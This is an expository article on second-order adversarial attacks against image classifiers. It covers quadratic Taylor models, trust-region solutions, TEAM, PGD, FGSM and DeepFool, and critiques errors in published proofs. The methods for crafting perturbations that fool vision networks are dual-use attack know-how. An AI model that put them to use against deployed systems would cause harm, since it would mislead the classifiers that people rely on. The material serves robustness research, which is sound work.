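# Second-order adversarial attacks on neural networks: Taylor expansion, the Gauss-Newton approximation and comparison with gradient attacks

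## Attacks, gradients and curvature

A second-order adversarial attack uses both the slope and the curvature of a neural network's output to make the network misclassify an input. The better-known attacks use only the slope: they compute the gradient, the rate at which some score of the network changes as each pixel changes, and step along it. Researchers have developed both kinds mostly on image classifiers, often using two small datasets, MNIST (28×28 grey images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32×32 colour images of animals and vehicles in ten classes).

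An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that the network gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term, and one of its comparisons shows how much more the direction of a change matters than its size. On a small MNIST network, with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors.

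Finding such directions from derivatives requires white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the network and its weights. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ caps the size of the change $\delta$, measured in a chosen norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Common $\ell_\infty$ budgets are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change with an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, while a common $\ell_2$ budget on the same dataset is 0.5.

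### Loss, logit and confidence

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, the logit $z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, the confidences $s_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log s_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. An attacker can try to raise $L$, lower $z_y$ or lower $s_y$. A targeted attack can instead raise the logit or confidence of the target class. Lowering $z_y$ alone may not change the predicted class, because the other logits can fall with it, so many attacks use the difference between two logits.

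These choices can matter a great deal in practice. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is

$$\nabla L = -(1-s_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} s_i\,\nabla z_i .$$

When the network is nearly certain, $s_y$ is close to 1 and the other confidences are close to 0, so every term shrinks, and computer arithmetic may round the whole gradient to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a defended CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero almost everywhere for this reason. An attack on its cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 79.67%. A similar attack on a ratio of logit differences, aimed at nine target classes in turn, found adversarial examples that the first had missed and lowered accuracy to 41.16%.

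### Straight steps: FGSM and PGD

Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss at the input $x$. If the loss has no bend near $x$, then

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top \delta .$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget each pixel can move by up to $\epsilon$ regardless of what the others do. The best change on such a surface is to move every pixel the full distance in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

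This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives the same way. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the same reasoning gives $\delta = \epsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$. FGSM needs only one gradient computation, but it assumes that the loss is linear across the entire budget. This assumption is enough to find the worst perturbation in logistic regression, but it is not guaranteed to do so in a deep network.

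Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because they behave so linearly. In a high-dimensional input, many tiny changes that push the output in the same direction add up to a large change in the output. Their evidence was the success of FGSM, which raised the error rate of a maxout network, a type built from piecewise linear units, to 89.4% on MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$.

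Later measurements make it hard to defend the strong claim that networks are linear along the FGSM step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an input and its FGSM counterpart usually lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM can still succeed without linearity, as long as the gradient at the original input remains a decent guide over the length of the step.

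Projected gradient descent (PGD) asks for less still. It takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x^t))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the point back inside the budget if it has left, which for $\ell_\infty$ means clipping each pixel. PGD assumes the loss is linear only over a distance of about $\alpha$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, starting from a random point inside the budget. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained to resist attack, had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The ten-point gap between FGSM and twenty-step PGD roughly measures how much weaker an attack is when it assumes the loss is linear all the way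 to the edge of the budget.

PGD thus follows a curved surface in short straight steps. It never uses the curvature to choose a step's direction or length, and the user has to set $\alpha$ by hand. Croce and Hein blamed the fixed step size for some of PGD's failures and proposed Auto-PGD, which halves the step when progress stalls. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six PGD settings on 32 of 43 networks. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) disputes this advantage, reporting experiments in which Auto-PGD often does no better than fixed-step PGD and sometimes does worse.

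### Fixed budgets and smallest perturbations

FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, which try to maximize the loss with a perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$ and may fail to change the prediction. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

DeepFool is the simplest example. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started with two classes and a score $f(x)$ whose sign decides between them. The decision boundary is where $f = 0$. Let $g$ now stand for the gradient of $f$. Treating $f$ as straight, the attacker wants the shortest $\delta$ with $f(x) + g^\top\delta = 0$, which is

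$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|g\|_2^2}\,g .$$

If $f(x) = 2$ and the gradient has length 4, the estimated distance to the boundary is 0.5. Because $f$ is curved, the first step usually lands short of the boundary or beyond it, so DeepFool repeats the calculation from the new point until the label changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to put the input safely across the boundary. With more than two classes, it makes the same estimate for each rival class and moves the input towards the nearest boundary. The procedure is a version of Newton's method for finding roots, which uses only first derivatives, unlike Newton's method for maximising or minimising a function, which also uses second derivatives.

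On GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm, against 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison is rather unfair to FGSM, because FGSM changes every pixel by design and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single $\epsilon$ for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. They also noticed that on some datasets no $\epsilon$, however large, made FGSM succeed on every image, whereas a large enough step would always fool a linear classifier.

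Researchers measure fixed-budget attacks by their success rate at a given $\epsilon$, and minimum-norm attacks by the mean or median size of their perturbations. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that neither number allows a direct comparison between the two families, and that researchers who compare a new attack with older ones often give them different numbers of passes through the network. They tested 102 attack implementations and found that implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results. These problems alone are reason to doubt a small margin between a second-order attack and a particular implementation of PGD.

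### The quadratic model and its cost

To account for the bend, one keeps another term of the Taylor expansion:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

In this quadratic model, $H$ is the input Hessian, whose entry $H_{ij} = \partial^2 L/\partial x_i\partial x_j$ is the rate at which the slope for pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ changes. Unlike the gradient, the off-diagonal entries show which pixels, when changed together, increase the loss more (or less) than their separate slopes would suggest.

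The Hessian is hard to use directly because of its size. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so its Hessian is 784×784, with 614,656 entries. A CIFAR-10 image has 32×32×3 = 3,072 values, so its Hessian has about 9.4 million entries and takes up about 38 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Each Hessian covers one image and one score, so an attack that uses the curvature of all ten logits needs ten of them per image. At the 224×224 resolution common for ImageNet, a single Hessian has over 22 billion entries. Researchers therefore look for ways to approximate the Hessian, or to use it without storing the full matrix.

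The choice among loss, logit and confidence also has different consequences when an attack uses curvature. Because $s_y = e^{-L}$, the gradient of the confidence is $-s_y\,g$, which lies along the same line as the gradient of the loss. FGSM therefore takes the same step whether it raises the loss or lowers the confidence (rounding aside). The Hessian of the confidence is $s_y(gg^\top - H)$, which is not generally a multiple of the loss Hessian $H$, so quadratic models of the loss and the confidence can lead to different perturbations.

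Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so each logit is piecewise linear in the input. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) note in *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* that the Hessian of a logit is then zero almost everywhere. The logit's gradient changes only at the boundaries between pieces, where second derivatives do not exist. Inside each piece, a quadratic model of the logit is therefore identical to the linear model, and any curvature in the loss or the confidence comes from the softmax.

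### Who used curvature first

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TEAM*, minimise a quadratic model of a class score, and they present this as the first attempt to use second-order gradients to generate adversarial examples. That needs qualifying, because curvature entered the subject with the very first attack. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest $\delta$ that would make the network output a chosen label $l$ while keeping all pixels between 0 and 1. This was too hard to solve directly, so they minimised

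$$c\,\|\delta\| + L(x+\delta,\, l)$$

and searched over the constant $c$. Their optimiser was L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method. After each step it stores the step $s$ and the change $q$ in the gradient that came with it. A Hessian $B$ that fits the observation should satisfy $Bs = q$, and from the last few such pairs L-BFGS works out a step close to the one that the true Hessian would have given. It needs only gradients and never builds the matrix.

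Two other papers are closer precedents for TEAM. Yao and colleagues (2018) used a quadratic model of a logit difference that included the Hessian. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) based an attack on the direction in which the loss curves upward most, for use where the gradient has nearly vanished. These precedents narrow TEAM's priority claim to the particular way it solves its quadratic model and approximates the Hessian.

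### Adversarial training and the first-order adversary

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is a fixed-budget attack. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that even the worst perturbation does little harm. If training could drive the worst-case loss close to zero, no attack within the budget would work. But training can use only the maxima that an actual attack finds, so a weak inner attack may produce a network that resists only that attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples and cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets, networks trained this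 way overfit to FGSM's narrow range of perturbations and had no robustness against PGD. With small budgets, where the loss was often close to linear, FGSM was a reasonable substitute for PGD.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested the strength of PGD by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at local maxima that were far apart, with angles of nearly 90° between them, but the loss at those maxima was almost the same every time. Based on this result, the paper conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find maxima with much higher loss than PGD does, and that a network robust to PGD would be robust to every "first-order adversary". *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still introduces PGD in these terms.

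This conjecture is the main reason a second-order attack would matter. It covers only attackers limited to gradients, and Mądry and colleagues allowed that isolated, much higher maxima might exist where first-order methods rarely reach them. They left out stronger attackers because nearly all optimisation in machine learning is first-order. If the Hessian led to those higher maxima, PGD-trained networks would be less robust than they look, and training on the new examples might fix this. A second-order attack could also be useful by reaching the same maxima as PGD in fewer steps.

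The line between first and second order is blurrier than the phrase suggests, though. L-BFGS infers curvature from gradients alone, and one can estimate the product of the Hessian with any vector $v$ by subtracting two gradients:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(x+\xi v) - \nabla L(x)}{\xi}$$

for a small $\xi$. Read literally, the conjecture already covers attacks of this sort, and predicts that they will gain little over PGD.

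The original PGD results left some room for stronger attacks. Croce and Hein attacked the networks of Mądry and colleagues with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, none of which uses a Hessian. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss accounted for most of the drop. On MNIST, robust accuracy fell from 89.62% to 88.50%. The strongest single attack on MNIST was a random search that uses no gradients, which reduced accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for Auto-PGD.

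## Solving the quadratic model within a perturbation budget

An attack built on the quadratic model must find the perturbation within the budget that changes the model's value the most. TEAM does this for a class score, and Qian and colleagues define six objectives for it. Here $y$ is the correct class and $t$ is the class a targeted attack aims for.

| Objective | Score | Use |
|---|---|---|
| $T_1$ | $z_y$ | untargeted, minimise |
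| $T_2$ | $z_t$ | targeted, maximise |
| $T_3$ | $z_t - \max_{i\neq t} z_i$ | targeted, maximise |
| $T_4$ | $s_y$ | untargeted, minimise |
| $T_5$ | $s_t$ | targeted, maximise |
| $T_6$ | $s_t - \max_{i\neq t} s_i$ | targeted, maximise |

The untargeted attack has four steps:

1. Choose the logit $z_y$ or the confidence $s_y$ as the score $f$, and compute its gradient and Hessian at the original image $x$.
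2. Set the budget $C$ to 0.5.
3. Use Lagrange multipliers to minimise $f(x) + \nabla f^\top\delta + \tfrac12\delta^\top\nabla^2 f\,\delta$ subject to $\|\delta\|_p \le C$.
4. Run the network on $x+\delta$. If the label has changed, stop. Otherwise add 0.1 to $C$ and return to step 3.

The targeted attack maximises instead, and stops when the network outputs $t$. Because the budget $C$ grows in steps, both versions of TEAM are in practice minimum-norm attacks, accurate to about one increment of $C$.

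TEAM computes the derivatives only once, at the original image, while PGD and DeepFool recompute the gradient after every step. Trying each larger $C$ therefore takes one small optimisation and one forward pass, but it uses the same quadratic model further from the original image, where the model is less accurate. $T_3$ and $T_6$ take more computation because they require a quadratic model of every class.

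A logit is a useful choice for $f$ only if it has curvature with respect to the input. Qian and colleagues used networks with ReLU convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of sigmoid units, whose curvature gives the logits a nonzero Hessian. On a network with only ReLU units, $T_1$ and $T_2$ would reduce to a step along the gradient.

The confidence still has curvature on a ReLU network. But in their published formula for its Hessian, Qian and colleagues differentiate the logit gradients and treat the softmax weights multiplying them as constants. This omits terms that make up the entire Hessian on a ReLU network. Code that relies on automatic differentiation would include them anyway.

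### Expanding the loss instead

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Defense Based on Second-order Adversarial Examples*, replaced the class score with the cross-entropy loss, which the attacker maximises under the constraint $\|\delta\|_2^2 \le C$. Their algorithm doesn't use Lagrange multipliers. It climbs the quadratic model in small steps,

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g + H\delta),$$

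where $g$ and $H$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss at $x$. The algorithm as printed has no step that brings $\delta$ back inside the budget.

PGD takes the same kind of step, but uses the network's gradient at $x+\delta$, which $g+H\delta$ only approximates. The approximation seems unlikely to save time, since computing a full Hessian usually takes one Hessian-vector product per pixel value, or 3,072 on CIFAR-10, while PGD typically needs a few dozen gradients. The remaining argument for the quadratic model, which the TEAM papers also make, is that it is smoother than the network and so has fewer poor local optima. This may be true, but an optimum of the model helps only if it is also effective against the network.

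The 2021 paper also offers a proof that second-order examples are stronger than PGD's. It considers a two-class network, which misclassifies the input once the loss $L$ reaches $\log 2$. Let $\lambda_{\max}$ be the largest eigenvalue of $H$, which is the strongest upward curvature in any direction. In the quadratic model, a perturbation of length $r$ can change the label only if

$$\|g\|_2\, r + \tfrac12\lambda_{\max} r^2 \ge \log 2 - L .$$

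For positive $\lambda_{\max}$, this gives a lower bound on the length:

$$r \ge \frac{\sqrt{\|g\|_2^2 + 2\lambda_{\max}(\log 2 - L)} - \|g\|_2}{\lambda_{\max}} .$$

Qian and colleagues have the term $L - \log 2$ under the square root. This term is negative for a correctly classified image, so their lower bound on the perturbation's length is also negative and, for that reason alone, smaller than the length of PGD's perturbation. The proof still fails with the sign corrected, because the bound applies to every attack on the quadratic model, including PGD, and the proof compares it with the longest perturbation PGD could produce, which moves every pixel by the full 0.3.

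### The exact solution under an ℓ2 budget

Consider an attacker who wants to maximise the rise in the loss,

$$m(d) = g^\top d + \tfrac12 d^\top H d \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d\|_2 \le \epsilon .$$

In optimisation, this is the trust-region subproblem. A multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ turns the constraint into a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(d,\lambda) = m(d) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big(\|d\|_2^2 - \epsilon^2\big).$$

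Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives $g + Hd - \lambda d = 0$, or

$$(\lambda I - H)\,d = g .$$

A perturbation $d$ within the budget is a global maximum if it satisfies this equation and two further conditions. First, $\lambda I - H$ must be positive semidefinite, meaning that $\lambda$ is at least as large as every eigenvalue of $H$. Second, either $d$ uses the whole budget or $\lambda = 0$.

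To prove that $d$ is optimal, consider any other perturbation $d'$ within the budget. The penalty term is zero or positive, so $m(d') \le \mathcal{L}(d',\lambda)$. As a function of $d'$, $\mathcal{L}$ has the Hessian $H - \lambda I$, which has no positive eigenvalues, so $\mathcal{L}$ is concave and reaches its maximum at its stationary point $d$. Hence $m(d') \le \mathcal{L}(d',\lambda) \le \mathcal{L}(d,\lambda) = m(d)$.

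To find $\lambda$, the attacker can start just above $\lambda_{\max}$ and increase it. The length of $d = (\lambda I - H)^{-1}g$ then shrinks steadily towards zero, so a one-dimensional search finds the value at which the length is $\epsilon$. The search can fail if $g$ has no component along the direction of greatest upward curvature, because $d$ may then be too short even at $\lambda_{\max}$. In that case the attacker sets $\lambda = \lambda_{\max}$ and adds enough of that direction to $d$ to bring its length up to $\epsilon$. If no direction curves upward, the maximum may also lie inside the budget, with $\lambda = 0$. If the gradient is zero and some direction curves upward, the solution lies along the direction of greatest upward curvature, which Li and colleagues used in their attack.

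TEAM's untargeted problem is the same with the signs reversed, so $\delta$ must satisfy $(\nabla^2 f + \lambda I)\,\delta = -\nabla f$, with $\nabla^2 f + \lambda I$ positive semidefinite. Once the attacker has the Hessian's eigenvectors, solving for another value of $C$ takes only another one-dimensional search.

### An example with two pixels

Take $g = (1,\,0.2)$, $H = \mathrm{diag}(1,\,10)$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$. The loss is steeper along the first pixel but curves much more along the second.

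A step of length 0.5 along the gradient is $d = (0.490,\,0.098)$. The slope contributes 0.510 and the curvature 0.168, so the quadratic model rises by about 0.68.

For the exact solution, the equation gives $d_1 = 1/(\lambda-1)$ and $d_2 = 0.2/(\lambda-10)$, with $\lambda$ at least 10. The length is 0.5 when $\lambda \approx 10.41$, which gives $d \approx (0.11,\,0.49)$. The slope now contributes only 0.20, but the curvature contributes 1.20, so the model rises by about 1.40.

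The advantage depends heavily on the budget:

| ℓ2 budget | Rise along the gradient | Largest possible rise | Angle between the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0527 | 0.0530 | 8° |
| 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.290 | 49° |
| 0.5 | 0.678 | 1.403 | 66° |

When the budget $\epsilon$ is small enough, the gradient is nearly the best direction whatever the curvature. Curvature starts to matter when $\epsilon\lambda_{\max}$ is about as large as the gradient's norm, which happens at $\epsilon \approx 0.1$ in this example.

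But the comparison is with a single gradient step. The attacker could instead measure the gradient again at $(0.490,\,0.098)$, where it is $g + Hd = (1.49,\,1.18)$, and replace the perturbation with one of full length in that direction. The model then rises by 1.01. Repeating this twice brings the rise to 1.37 and then 1.40. The new gradients reflect the curvature, so a first-order attack that recomputes them can find the same perturbation without computing $H$.

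The example also shows why the condition on $\lambda I - H$ matters. The point $(0.12,\,-0.49)$ satisfies the same equation with $\lambda \approx 9.59$ and uses the whole budget, but it raises the model by only 1.21. Another solution, with $\lambda \approx 3.00$, raises it by 0.62, less than the plain gradient step does. Both multipliers are positive, but they violate the condition because they are below the largest eigenvalue of $H$, which is 10. In the January 2020 version of TEAM, Qian and colleagues solve for $\delta$ using the stationarity equation, the budget and the sign of the multiplier, without listing the eigenvalue condition. Both of these points meet those requirements, as does the maximizer.

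### Why there is no duality gap

For any $\lambda$, the maximum of $\mathcal{L}(d,\lambda)$ over $d$ is an upper bound on what an attack within the budget can achieve on the quadratic model. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest such bound. Any difference between this bound and the true maximum within the budget is the duality gap.

For the $\ell_2$ norm, the dual problem gives the exact maximum of the quadratic model even when $H$ has both positive and negative eigenvalues. The proof above does not depend on the signs of the eigenvalues, and it ends with $\mathcal{L}(d,\lambda) = m(d)$, so the bound equals the maximum. Wang and Xia (2014), in *Strong Duality for Generalized Trust Region Subproblem*, confirm that the trust-region subproblem has no duality gap even though it is not convex. Both 2020 versions of TEAM solve a dual problem but are too cautious for this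 norm, claiming only an "approximately optimal" solution. Their reason is that a network's Hessian may have eigenvalues of both signs, which makes the problem non-convex, and the usual guarantee of a zero gap covers only convex problems.

The general result behind this is the S-lemma, which Yakubovich proved in 1971. Take two quadratic functions $q$ and $h$, where $h(d) < 0$ for at least one $d$. If no point satisfies both $q(d) < 0$ and $h(d) \le 0$, then some $\mu \ge 0$ makes $q(d) + \mu h(d) \ge 0$ for every $d$. Let $h(d) = \|d\|_2^2 - \epsilon^2$ and $q(d) = m^* - m(d)$, where $m^*$ is the true maximum. Within the budget, $m(d)$ never exceeds $m^*$, so the lemma gives a multiplier $\mu$ that proves $m^*$ is the maximum.

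A change of variables gives a more intuitive explanation. Xia (2019), in *A survey of hidden convex optimization*, rotates the axes to line up with the eigenvectors of the Hessian. In the attacker's version of the problem, this leaves

$$\sum_i \big(b_i v_i + \tfrac12 h_i v_i^2\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i v_i^2 \le \epsilon^2 ,$$

where $h_i$ are the eigenvalues and $v_i$ and $b_i$ are the components of $d$ and $g$ along the new axes. Each $v_i$ should have the same sign as $b_i$, so only its square $w_i = v_i^2$ remains to be chosen:

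$$\sum_i \big(|b_i|\sqrt{w_i} + \tfrac12 h_i w_i\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i w_i \le \epsilon^2,\; w_i \ge 0 .$$

The curvature terms are now linear and the square roots are concave, so this is a convex optimisation problem whatever the signs of the eigenvalues.

The form of the constraint matters, though. Qian and colleagues bound the squared norm in their January version, as in the derivation above, but their July version uses the penalty $\lambda(\|\delta\|_p - C)$ with the norm unsquared. If the score curves downward in any direction, the quadratic term falls faster than this penalty grows, so the minimum over $\delta$ is minus infinity for every $\lambda$ and the dual is useless. For targeted attacks, the July version also wrongly adds the penalty to the score being maximised instead of subtracting it.

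### Pixel limits and the ℓ∞ norm

TEAM's original problem also requires every pixel to stay between 0 and 1. The quadratic problem it solves drops this requirement, and neither of the untargeted algorithms printed in the paper clips the result. Many MNIST pixels are exactly 0, so an unclipped perturbation can easily push some of them below 0.

Adding the pixel limits to the $\ell_2$ problem would remove the general guarantee of a zero gap. *Hidden convexity of quadratic systems and its application to quadratic programming* (2026) proves hidden convexity for a system of two quadratic functions but shows that it does not generally hold for systems of quadratic inequalities. $T_3$ and $T_6$ have the same problem even without pixel limits, because the target class has to beat the quadratic models of all the other classes at once.

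Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the allowed perturbations form a box. If $H$ is diagonal, the problem splits into one easy problem per pixel. In the two-pixel example, the quadratic model's maximum over a box of half-width 0.5 is at $(0.5,\,0.5)$, which is the FGSM step. The curvature therefore doesn't change the $\ell_\infty$ attack direction here, although it made the gradient a poor $\ell_2$ direction.

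Off-diagonal entries of $H$ make the best direction for each pixel depend on how the others move. If $H_{12} = H_{21} = -1$, moving both pixels up raises the model by 1.73, while moving the first up and the second down raises it by 2.03, so the second pixel should now move against its own slope. With 784 pixels there are $2^{784}$ combinations of signs, and there is no general shortcut for finding the best one. Xia notes that minimising a quadratic over vectors of +1s and −1s includes Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Max-Cut is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently.

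Hladík, Černý and Rada (2019), in *A new polynomially solvable class of quadratic optimization problems with box constraints*, state that maximising a quadratic over a box takes polynomial time if the quadratic is concave, but is NP-hard in general if it curves upward in even one direction. According to *On Exact and Inexact RLT and SDP-RLT Relaxations of Quadratic Programs* (2023), even approximating a local optimum of a non-convex problem of this kind is NP-hard. TEAM is therefore right to claim only an approximate solution for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. These results concern the worst case, and the Hessians of real networks may be easier. For instance, Hladík and colleagues prove that the problem takes polynomial time if the rank of the matrix stays fixed as the number of variables grows. Inside one linear piece of a ten-class ReLU network, the loss Hessian has a rank of at most nine, although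 this doesn't guarantee a fast attack.

### Where the quadratic model fails

An exact solution of the quadratic model is useful only where the model approximates the network well. If the Hessian changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, the model's error is at most $M\|\delta\|^3/6$. This bound is small near the input, but it grows faster with $\|\delta\|$ than the linear and quadratic terms.

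When the quadratic model approximates a confidence, the softmax alone can cause large errors. Suppose a two-class network's logits differ by 2, giving a confidence of 0.881 in the correct class. At the decision boundary, where the difference is zero, the quadratic model predicts a confidence of 0.511, close to the true 0.5, while a linear model predicts 0.671. After the same change in the logit difference again, the quadratic model predicts −0.18, when the true value is 0.12. If the logits start 10 apart, the quadratic model predicts 0.997 at the boundary. TEAM can still succeed despite such errors because it checks the network's actual label, but a larger $C$ helps only if the model still gives a useful direction.

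The ReLU kinks are a separate problem, because a quadratic model built inside one linear piece contains no information about the slope in the next piece. The attacker can therefore infer little from a good fit near the input about how far that fit extends.

The loss of some networks changes direction too often for a quadratic to fit. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255 and measured its accuracy under FGSM steps of various lengths. Accuracy was low at 2/255 and high at 6/255, and the pattern was reversed for steps in the opposite direction. If the loss of a typical image follows this pattern, it must switch between rising and falling at least twice along the line, which a quadratic can do only once.

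That network had suffered catastrophic overfitting, in which training on single-step attacks produces a network that resists them but has almost no accuracy under PGD. Teymourian and colleagues found that its loss surface was nearly linear before the collapse, so a quadratic model would have added little to the gradient. The quadratic model is most useful between these extremes, where the surface bends noticeably but steadily across the budget. Teymourian and colleagues think Hessian-based solutions require too much computation for large problems, and they use a quadratic model only to choose how far to move along a given direction.

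### The trust-region attack

An attacker can also take a short step, build a new model at the point reached, and limit the length of the next step according to how accurate the last prediction was. Yao and colleagues based their 2018 attack on this idea, which comes from trust-region methods in optimisation.

The attack first chooses a rival class $i$, usually the one whose boundary seems nearest by DeepFool's linear estimate. It then tries to lower the logit difference $z_y - z_i$. At each iteration it minimises a quadratic model of this difference within a radius $r$, clips the new image to the valid pixel range, and computes

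$$\rho = \frac{\text{actual change in } z_y - z_i}{\text{change that the model predicted}} .$$

If $\rho$ is above 0.9, the quadratic model was accurate, and the attack multiplies the radius by a factor greater than 1. If $\rho$ is below 0.5, the attack divides the radius by that factor, and otherwise it leaves the radius unchanged. The attack repeats this until the label changes. Textbook trust-region methods also reject a step after a very poor prediction, but this algorithm as printed keeps every step and only shortens the next one.

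The radius limits each step, whereas TEAM's $C$ limits the whole perturbation. So each step can be optimal for its own model, but the total perturbation may not be the smallest possible.

On a ReLU network the attack needs no Hessian. The best step is then $-r\,g/\|g\|_2$ under $\ell_2$ or $-r\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ under $\ell_\infty$, where $g$ is the gradient of the logit difference. Yao and colleagues used this first-order version for their main comparisons with DeepFool and with the Carlini-Wagner attack. The latter minimises the size of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty for failing to change the label, and it is slow because it needs extensive tuning. The average $\ell_2$ perturbations, as a percentage of the image's own $\ell_2$ norm, were:

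| Dataset and network | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Trust region, adaptive radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.80% | 0.62% | 0.66% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.89% | 0.66% | 0.72% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.14% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.17% | 0.19% | 0.14% |

The trust-region attack beat DeepFool on all four networks, although DeepFool was faster. The trust-region attack was much faster than Carlini-Wagner, taking 1.02 seconds per image on ResNet-50 compared with 27.04. On VGG-16, a version of it was 37.5 times as fast as Carlini-Wagner.

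Some worst-case results are weaker than the averages suggest. On VGG-16, the largest perturbation needed for any image was 4.4% with DeepFool, 3.8% with the trust-region attack's adaptive radius and only 1.1% with Carlini-Wagner. A fixed radius that Yao and colleagues tuned by hand reduced the trust-region figure to 1.2%. They also claim perturbations up to 3.9 times smaller than DeepFool's, which they attribute to the worst case on Wide ResNet when attacking the hardest target class. But their table for that test lists 8.74% for DeepFool and 6.23% for the trust-region attack, a ratio of 1.4.

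Carlini-Wagner did worse on average than DeepFool on ImageNet, which is odd because it searches explicitly for small perturbations. Its settings may have been poor. Cinà and colleagues also warn that giving attacks the same number of iterations does not make a comparison fair, because some attacks make more passes through the network per iteration or run an inner search in each one.

That warning matters even more for the second-order version. Yao and colleagues tested it on two CIFAR-10 networks with the Swish activation function, a smooth alternative to ReLU that gives the logits a nonzero Hessian. They found each step with the Lanczos algorithm, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian and solves the quadratic problem within the span of the few resulting directions. In the two-pixel example, $g$ and $Hg = (1,\,2)$ would already span the plane. The team fixed the radius at 1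 and compared accuracy after the same number of iterations.

The Swish version of AlexNet had 76.6% accuracy without an attack. The two attacks differed most after three iterations, when accuracy was 10.73% under the second-order attack and 12.45% under the first-order one. After ten iterations, accuracy was 0.44% and 0.46%, respectively. On a fully connected network, the second-order attack was slightly worse after one iteration, leaving accuracy at 47.84% compared with 47.63%, and slightly better from then on.

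The Hessian improved the direction of most steps, but only a little, and each step took more computation. A single Hessian-vector product takes at least about as much work as another gradient. On AlexNet, four iterations of the first-order attack reduced accuracy to 5.53%, about half the accuracy that remained after three iterations of the second-order attack. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their second-order attack requires significantly more computation, which they attribute to the lack of a closed-form solution to a non-convex problem. Under an $\ell_2$ radius, however, a one-dimensional search finds the global optimum despite the non-convexity. Most of the computation goes into getting enough information about the Hessian.

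## The Gauss-Newton step for a single class score

TEAM also has a variant that takes less computation because it never calculates a Hessian. Qian and colleagues based it on the Gauss-Newton method, a standard technique for fitting models to data by least squares, which needs only first derivatives. With a single class score, the method reduces to a step along the gradient, so the variant is a first-order attack.

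### Squaring the score

Let $f$ be the logit or confidence of one class, and $g$ its gradient at the current image. The Gauss-Newton method needs a cost made of squares, so the attack minimises $\tfrac12 f^2$ instead of $f$. The first and second derivatives of this cost are

$$\nabla\big(\tfrac12 f^2\big) = f g, \qquad \nabla^2\big(\tfrac12 f^2\big) = gg^\top + f\,\nabla^2 f .$$

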